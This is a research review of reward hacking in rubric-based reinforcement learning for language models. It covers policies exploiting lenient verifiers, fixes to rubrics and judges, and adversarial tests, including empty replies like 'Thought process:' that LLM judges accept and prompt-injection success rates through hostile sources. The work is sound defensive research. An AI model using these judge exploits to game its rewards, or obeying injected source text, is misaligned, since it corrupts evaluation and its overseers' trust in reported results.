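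Reweighting the criteria left the second score at 25.3. Shortening the answers by 42% also did little, raising it to 27.1, so length alone was not the cause. Combining the same criteria in a different way recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing them contributes to the problem. This does not rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because a rubric that omits false claims would still omit them no matter how its criteria were combined.

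### How far the evidence goes

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so they could not tell how much the results depended on chance. Later work makes chance an unlikely explanation, at least in medicine, where Ryu and colleagues found the same reversal and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports it for three training runs at each of two model sizes.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved, though they suggest the model may have worked new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

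Nearly all of this evidence comes from model judges, which can disagree sharply. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in about 90% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in about 1%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids model judges by using tasks with rules that a program can check exactly. The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters against deliberately faulty verifiers while the exact checker scored every output. Compared with training on the exact score, one lenient verifier reduced the true reward in every replication, and a second reduced it more. This confirms that policies exploit lenient verifiers, but it can't show whether satisfying an incomplete medical rubric makes advice worse.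 None of these studies tested that directly by having physicians compare the trained and untrained models' answers without knowing which was which.

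## Changes to rubric rewards meant to prevent exploitation

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 change how training uses the rubric, to make the verifier's mistakes and the rubric's gaps harder to exploit. One hides some criteria at each step, another stops the policy from sacrificing one quality to improve another, and the other three rewrite criteria during training.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Many rubrics include general criteria such as "well organised". If the policy learns that a bulleted summary always earns this point, RL reinforces the summary at every step, on every prompt with a similar criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such shortcuts less dependable by leaving out criteria at random:

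1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A random draw removes about 30% or 50% of the prompt's criteria, always leaving at least three.
3. The verifier grades every criterion in a single call, but the reward counts only the remaining ones.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.
5. The next time the prompt comes up, there is a new draw.

The reward must score all 16 answers on the same criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two answers both meet the first three and miss the last three. If the reward counted the first three for one answer and the last three for the other, they would score 1 and 0 despite being equally good, and GRPO would favor the first answer by chance. With a shared subset, they always get the same score.

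Dropout also makes a narrow lead less reliable than a broad one. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, and two answers both score 4 points above the group average on the full rubric. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, so after dropout it leads by either 4 points or 0. The other gains 1 point on each of four criteria, so it keeps a lead of 1 to 3 points seven times out of eight. Both leads average 2 points, but the variance is 4 for the narrow lead and 1 for the broad one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

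They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the policy on different prompts and rubrics. The medical test was the hard part of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

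| Test and model size | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In the largest science run without dropout, the score peaked at 67.5% before falling to the average of 50.4%. With half the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8% and then averaged 57.4%. A developer who can have a stronger judge grade the checkpoints would do better to stop a run without dropout at its peak than to continue a dropout run for 600 steps. In the same science runs, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to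 29.5% with dropout, so the policy was still being rewarded for many criteria it had not met.

The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting in the table, the four-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden, which had shown the largest medical gain. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at the largest model size are harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has repeated those runs.

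Hiding too many criteria is counterproductive. With about 60% hidden, the largest medical model scored 27.7%, slightly worse than with none hidden, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut while the other is hidden. At a 50% dropout rate, two copies dropped independently are both hidden only 25% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group together, so both copies are hidden 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

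### Making answers compete on each dimension

Dropout makes shortcuts less dependable, but a rubric with nine points for content and one for style still rewards content far more. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions (instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety) and tracked each one during training. The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stalled and the score on criteria for conciseness fell steadily. The policy was gaining points elsewhere by listing redundant content.

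Their first remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), changes how the criteria combine:

1. Before training, GPT-5.4 assigns each criterion to a dimension.
2. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the algorithm calculates a separate score for each dimension that the prompt's rubric covers.
3. Within the group, the algorithm standardises each dimension's scores separately, in the same way that GRPO standardises total rewards.
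4. It averages the standardised scores with equal weights and standardises the result again to get each answer's advantage.

Suppose content has 90% of a rubric's weight and style has 10%, and the policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Content | Style | Weighted total | Advantage from the total | Advantage from FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | +1.15 | +0.59 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.56 | +1.22 |
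| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | −1.52 | −1.41 |

The weighted total favours A, which has the most content but no style, whereas FRDA favours B, which has average content but is the only answer with good style.

A plain average of the two raw scores would also favour B, but style would affect the average more than content would, because the style scores are more spread out. When Xia and colleagues tried a plain average on chat prompts, the late-training score was 64.8, compared with 67.4 for ordinary weighted totals.

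Standardising in FRDA could magnify verifier errors in dimensions with few criteria. If all four answers deserve the style point and the verifier wrongly denies it to one, that answer's style score falls to 1.73 standard deviations below average. Standardising also gives style as much influence as factual reliability, which a developer may not want.

Xia and colleagues compared FRDA with Rubric Dropout by training Qwen3-4B on 6,400 prompts in each of three domains, with GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier. The scores are averages for steps 400 to 600. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers.

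| Benchmark | Weighted total | Better dropout run | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The GPQA-Diamond result is the most persuasive because it does not depend on a judge. FRDA had almost no advantage over dropout in medicine, where the rubrics spread their weight more evenly. This fits the explanation that FRDA works by correcting an imbalance. The results also give dropout some outside support, since it beat the weighted total on all four benchmarks at both dropout rates.

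FRDA did not stop answers from getting longer. Their average length grew by 37% between steps 400 and 600, almost as much as with the weighted total (38%). At the end of training, answers were 13% shorter with FRDA than with the weighted total.

### Recovering missing dimensions from preferences

Rebalancing cannot help with a quality that the rubric leaves out. The second remedy from Xia and colleagues, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), is meant to capture missing qualities by using an ordinary reward model trained on overall preferences. RSDC treats the reward model's score for each answer as one more dimension. Much of that score repeats what the rubric already measures, so RSDC subtracts the part that the rubric's dimensions predict and keeps the remainder.

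For example, suppose the rubric has one dimension, and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the preference scores. An answer is 1 standard deviation above average on the rubric and 1.4 standard deviations above average on preference. The rubric score predicts a preference score of 0.6, which leaves 0.8 unexplained. Dividing this by √(1 − 0.6²), which is also 0.8, restores a standard deviation of 1 and gives a score of 1.0. With several dimensions, a standard technique called Cholesky whitening repeats this calculation for each one in turn, so each dimension adds only what the earlier ones do not explain.

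On Arena-Hard, RSDC averaged 79.6 late in training. But the reward model alone reached 77.1, well above FRDA's 72.5, so most of the improvement over rubric training came from the reward model. Adding the rubric and preference rewards together gave 78.1. Arena-Hard also favours RSDC because it too measures preferences, and Xia and colleagues did not test RSDC in science or medicine. The remainder is also unlabelled, and may contain a real quality that the rubric missed or a bias in the reward model, such as one towards long answers.

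### Criteria that every answer meets

Even a well-chosen criterion stops teaching the policy anything once every answer meets it. Suppose the policy writes four ghost stories. The rubric gives 5 points for including the requested characters and setting, and 5 for an ending that explains the earlier clues. All four stories include the requested elements, but only two explain the clues:

| Story | Requested elements | Clues explained | Total | Advantage |
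|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | +1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

Without the first criterion, the totals would be 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. A criterion is *saturated* when every answer gets full marks on it, as here. It can become useful again if a later story omits one of the requested elements.

### Replacing saturated criteria

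Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace only saturated criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts from short creative requests:

1. The policy writes eight scripts, and the verifier, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores them on three to eight criteria.
2. The algorithm finds the criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks.
3. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and replaces up to three of those criteria with new ones, based on differences in quality that the rest of the rubric misses.
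4. The verifier scores the same scripts on the new criteria, which are worth as many points as the old ones.
5. GRPO updates the policy, and the revised rubric applies the next time the request comes up.

In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story received full marks for including the requested elements. The replacement criterion rewarded scripts for explaining the story's events. A script whose final reveal accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks. Another script, in which the ghost represented a fear of failure, scored zero because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

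The new criteria can reward a strength or penalise a flaw that GPT-5.4 identifies in the scripts. The average score across 12 fixed measures rose from 63.7 before training to 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics. Replacement criteria that rewarded strengths raised it to 74.0, and those that penalised flaws raised it to 75.8. Gunjal and colleagues had found that penalties written before training made no difference. It may be easier to describe a flaw in an existing script than to predict one.

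These scores are averages over four training runs. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts, so the policy could have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 rates highly. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from flaw-based training to those from fixed rubrics in all three types of video. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs without knowing which method had produced which script. The majority preferred the flaw-based script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13. The students were not professional screenwriters, but this is the only human comparison of trained models' answers that the five papers report.

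The policy mostly kept what it had learned from the old criteria. At the end of training, Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts for requests whose rubrics had changed, and 90.4% still got full marks on the replaced criteria. The gains outside scriptwriting were smaller. On WritingBench, a general writing test with a ten-point scale, the policy trained with flaw-based replacements scored 8.34 and the one trained with fixed rubrics scored 8.26, with one run each.

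### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria whether or not the existing ones are saturated. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the human-written rubric does not cover, including signs of exploitation, and turns them into criteria. Another model call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria for that update.

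Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention it. One adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Both answers get the same score, but Rezaei and colleagues consider the second addition a strength that a new criterion could reward. However, sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so that criterion would reward a false statement unless the model writing it caught the error.

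Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. On AlpacaEval, human-written rubrics alone raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and adding new criteria raised it to 55.0%. Much of this improvement came from longer answers. After AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, the win rate was 28.2% for the original model, 28.0% with human-written rubrics alone and 30.4% with the new criteria added. On GPQA-Diamond, where length cannot help, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%.

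For questions that need research, a model writing criteria from memory may miss recent or specialised facts. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore gave the rubric writer search results. They trained an agent with eight billion parameters to search for sources and write cited reports:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for most of the questions from web search results. These criteria remain in the rubric throughout.
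2. At each training step, the policy searches for sources and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports and the retrieved material, then writes new criteria. Some reward useful facts that a report found. Others penalise faults, such as copying a source word for word to raise the citation score.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The algorithm removes added criteria on which every report got the same score, and keeps a limited number of those with the most varied scores.

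RL raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. The evolving criteria explain only a small part of this gain, since in a separate comparison they added at most two points over the initial search-based criteria alone. The method did not depend on a strong judge. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, wrote and graded the criteria, and 59.6 when the GPT models did.

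Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores is risky, because an unreliable verifier also produces varied scores. Yang and colleagues tested a related method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses in a group score differently. Its final score on the medical test was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. Tian and colleagues adapted the DR Tulu method to scriptwriting, where it averaged 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Their version did not use search, which may be the method's main strength.

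### How well the repairs have been tested

| Repair | Who or what graded the tests | Repeated training runs | Human comparison | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | A stronger judge from another company | One setting | No | None |
| FRDA | An answer key for GPQA-Diamond, model judges for the rest | None reported | No | Sorting the criteria once |
| RSDC | A model judge | None reported | No | Running a reward model |
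| Online elicitation | Answer keys and other model judges, plus the training grader for rubric scores | None reported | No | About nine model calls per prompt at each step, plus the comparison answers |
| DR Tulu | Mostly the benchmarks' own judges | None in the main results | None in the main results | Writing criteria at every step of a run that took 27,000 GPU-hours |
| RARE | The model that wrote the new criteria, then a second model | Four | 60 pairs | 7.8% more model calls |

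Dropout is the fix best suited to verifier error, because it reduces how often a wrongly credited shortcut earns reward. It cannot add anything missing from the rubric. FRDA gives more influence to neglected criteria already in the rubric, while RSDC and the three rewriting methods are meant to fill gaps in it.

None of these repairs corrects the verifier's mistakes. If a lenient verifier wrongly passes all eight scripts on a criterion, RARE treats the criterion as met and may replace it, so the policy could stop being tested on something it never learned.

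It is also unclear whether judges without a rubric would still prefer the untrained model's medical answers, as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues repeated that comparison, and higher HealthBench scores can't substitute for it because they come from grading against rubrics.

Xia and colleagues suggest combining FRDA with dropout but have not tried it, and none of the five papers tests dropout together with rewriting. The largest policies in these experiments had eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether any of these changes would work on a frontier model.

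## Adversarial tests of judges, rubrics and sources

Rubric Dropout and the methods that rewrite criteria act while a policy is training against a flawed grader. Developers use adversarial testing to look for the flaws earlier, and they use the successful attacks to repair the system. For example, if a judge scores a padded answer above the original, the pair can become a training example that teaches the judge to prefer the original.

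### Pairs that differ in one feature

Ordinary preference data cannot easily show whether a judge scores answers higher just for being longer, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In one pair, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the first rewrite and "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the second.

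Three people judged each pair of answers. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, averaged 39.4%. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance.

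With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. A strong preference by a reward model is therefore not enough to show bias.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattery more highly, perhaps because it was about their own behaviour rather than a stranger's question.

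The reward models may have learned some of these biases from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

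To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the answer people had rejected, then trained the reward model to prefer the unchanged answer. Each feature needed 500 to 1,000 of these *counterfactual* pairs.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The changes below are in percentage points.

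| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated answer | Miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The researchers think the small increases for sycophancy and structure come from overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did. In the new training pairs, the answer with the feature always loses, which teaches a model to avoid lists even where readers want them. Developers would do better to compare a model's preferences with people's first, and correct only the features on which the two differ.

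The largest improvement, on vagueness, also depends on the researchers' own labels, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They did not train a policy against the repaired reward models, so it is unknown whether doing so would have produced less vague answers.

### Answers with no content

An LLM judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their RL runs collapsed and the policy wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" instead of solving problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these replies correct despite having the reference answers.

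The researchers then tried ten empty replies on five sets of questions, most of them mathematical. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases. A judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of these replies it accepts. The worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
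| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded and empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the repaired judge. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all marked as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers from earlier work. The added sentences included none of the ten test replies. Most of the fall in the average, from 12.6% to 1.1%, came from the ordinary graded answers, while the adversarial examples mainly helped with the worst case. They did not make the judge reject good answers too often, since its agreement with human graders barely changed (a kappa of 0.90 with them and 0.91 without).

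Changing the prompt had less predictable effects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the question and leaving only the reference answer and the reply cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, gives a possible reason for these errors: judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the reply. Removing the question prevents this. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised the smaller Qwen model's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

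### Newer judges

The newest judges rarely accept empty replies. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges with 14 kinds of worthless reply on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was essentially vulnerable only to a lone opening brace.

Judges' biases about style have changed more than they have disappeared. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated an established set of bias tests on five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. They sent each original prompt twice because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. If adding a cue changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the original prompt changes 4%, they attribute the 8-point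 difference to the cue.

Swapping the order of two answers used to reliably change a judge's verdict. By this measure, the effect was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for any of the 2026 judges. But an emotional tone or an added citation affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones.

All five new judges penalized padding, whereas testers usually check whether judges reward it. Earlier tests had mostly padded the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding would pass them easily. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the same penalty led judges to choose the worse one. Some of the judges' reactions may be reasonable, because the added citations were invented and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear as well as change its tone.

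Other studies disagree about whether judges favor longer answers, probably because they measured this bias differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity-bias scores below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer had been lengthened, and found a strong preference for the longer answer in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and a slight preference for the shorter one in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). A developer who plans to train a model against a judge should test the judge on the kind of answers that model will write.

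Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing text. The typical one cost 37 times less than a 2026 language-model judge, which makes them attractive for RL. Each was biased in at least three of the 12 tests. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. A cue could also shift the probability without changing the verdict, so a reward based on the probability would still favour the cue.

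### Repairing a rubric before training

A good judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves something out. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on tasks that cannot be completed as asked, each with a record of the claims that the evidence permits and prohibits. A sound rubric should score an honest answer above one written to exploit the rubric. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, rubrics from the best generator failed at least 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed the record never failed.

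Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such failures before a policy does. (Haocheng Yang is not the Yang who led the Rubric Dropout study.) Their system, RubricArmor, attacks and repairs each rubric in a loop:

1. A model writes a rubric from the user's request.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
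3. The verifier grades the answer. If it passes every criterion, a quality judge that cannot see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The verifier grades the same answer again. The revision stands only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.
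6. The loop starts again with the current rubric. It ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location and catches this error, but if the new criterion covers only the continent, a false claim about the city's river would still pass.

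Yang and colleagues first tested whether the repaired rubrics could identify the better of two answers. Across nine sets of pairs, rubrics straight from the model were right 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The average number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark), so the gain did not come from longer checklists.

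Writing out the bad answer mattered. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but did not try to make it bad. An imagined fault may not be a real one, and a criterion aimed at it can penalize good answers.

The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

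| Policy | Before RL | Unrepaired rubrics | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, but its lead over the best rival here is only 0.3 to 1.5 points, with one reported result per setting. The AlpacaEval judge does not see the training rubric, so a higher win rate is better evidence than a higher rubric score. However, even the unrepaired rubrics raised the win rate. The decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine therefore did not occur in these runs, and we can't tell whether RubricArmor would have prevented it.

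The policies also did better on the hard part of HealthBench, which the training rubrics did not cover. The seven-billion-parameter model's average rose from 28.9 to 32.2. Repairing the rubrics still improved its completeness score (up 4.8 points) more than its accuracy score (up 2.4).

By default, one model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) fills every role in the loop except the verifier, so the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer will all miss any fault that model does not recognise. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, changing only the model or process that confirms a failure gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores.

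### Hostile text in sources

Developers choose their judges and rubrics, but anyone can publish a web page that an assistant might find in a search. To steer the assistant, an attacker has to get the page retrieved and then get the model to rely on it. The page may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is known as *prompt injection*. It may also present a falsehood as fact, which checking citations will not catch because the cited page does support the claim.

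*COPEX* (2026) measures a broader version of this problem by testing models that receive hostile text through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, read the records of about 1,900 trials and decided whether each attack had succeeded.

| Model under attack | Success rate according to Haiku 4.5 | Success rate according to GPT-5.5 |
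|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.0% | 80.3% |

Both judges rated the Claude models the hardest to steer, but about a third of the attacks on them still worked. The exact rates are less certain because GPT-5.5 counted fewer successes than Haiku for every model except the two from Anthropic, which also makes Haiku. Haiku may be lenient towards related models, but the figures alone can't establish that.

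These rates do not directly apply to web search. The attacks in *COPEX* had already reached the model, whereas a planted page must first rank highly enough for the assistant to retrieve it. NPR and NewsGuard's test, in which chatbots debunked most of the false stories, is closer to ordinary use. A closed collection of papers, such as OpenScholar's, gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but it excludes most of what a reader of the news would ask about.

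### Which weakness a policy finds

An adversarial test finds only the failures that its designers or attacker model can produce. Even a complete list of a judge's weaknesses would not show which of them matter, because RL can reinforce a reply only if the policy writes it in the first place. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × judge's false-positive rate for the trick

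Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. The judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the policy uses it in only 0.3% of responses, so it is rewarded for that trick about 0.7 times per step. The judge accepts another trick only 60% of the time, but the policy uses it in 4% of responses and is rewarded for it about 6 times per step. A test of the judge alone would rank the first trick as more serious, even though the policy would probably learn the second.

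To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems, with some answers replaced by 14 known tricks at different rates. They then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems. Few answers to these earn a reward, so GRPO gives a successful trick about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy problems.

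Lyu and colleagues also tested a partial repair by repeating four runs with one trick blocked. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same trick as in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first, and it switched to a different one with a delay of only 10 and 20 training steps.

Retraining can also make a judge easier to exploit even as its accuracy on ordinary answers improves. Two of the judges were a small reasoning model and the same model fine-tuned as a verifier. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the rate at which the judge accepted a lone opening brace from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The developers were not trying to fix a known flaw,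 so this does not directly test methods such as Zhao and colleagues' retraining.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another exploit later replaced it because the judge accepted the new one more often, and some of these later exploits had started with low exposure. A developer who checks the judge only once, before training, would miss them.

The altered training examples also made the tricks artificially common. Without those examples, the policy produced only five tricks in 76,800 responses during one run and never exploited the judge. A larger policy might discover tricks without help, including some outside the 14 that the researchers' detectors recognise.

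## Revising AI-written papers against their experiment records

The policies that exploited judges in those experiments learned to do so through repeated rewards. A language model can also game a measure without such training if its prompt explains what the measure counts. Oh, Lee and colleagues encountered this problem in *Science or Slop?* while trying to improve AI-written scientific papers. They scored the papers on six measures and built a revision system that keeps an edit only if the original manuscript and the experiment records support it.

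### Six measures of disconnected writing

Oh and colleagues define *scientific slop* as recurring breakdowns in the connections between the parts of a paper. For example, a results table may be accurate and clearly laid out but unused by the rest of the paper. The copy-editors in the slop study marked faulty passages, whereas these faults can be found only by comparing one part of a paper with another.

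Each measure gives the share of units that have a particular fault:

score = faulty units / all units examined

If a paper has 20 sections, figures and tables in total, and other sections refer to only five of them, its cross-section reference score is 15/20, or 0.75.

| Group | Measure | Units examined | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Cross-section references | Sections and labelled figures, tables, equations, algorithms and theorems | No other section refers to it |
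| Structure | Macro redundancy | Sentences of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) | At least half the tokens lie in eight-token sequences that an earlier section already used |
| Argument | Argument graph | Key claims in the introduction | The sentence that best supports the claim comes after it |
| Argument | Citation isolation | Sentences that cite something, in the introduction and related work | The sentence mentions only one earlier work |
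| Artifacts | Figure exposition | Six kinds of explanatory material, such as experimental settings or a notation key | The diagram of the method contains it |
| Artifacts | Evidence gap | The whole paper, if it has a results table | The paper has no example input, output or case, even in an appendix |

A program can apply most of these rules directly, but the argument graph needs two language models. One labels the introduction's key claims, such as a limitation of earlier work or a claim of better results. The other estimates how strongly each of the other sentences supports a claim:

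support = average of [log P(token | other sentence, claim so far) − log P(token | claim so far)]

If the other sentence doubles the probability of every token in the claim, the support is log 2, or about 0.69. The sentence with the highest value counts as the claim's support.

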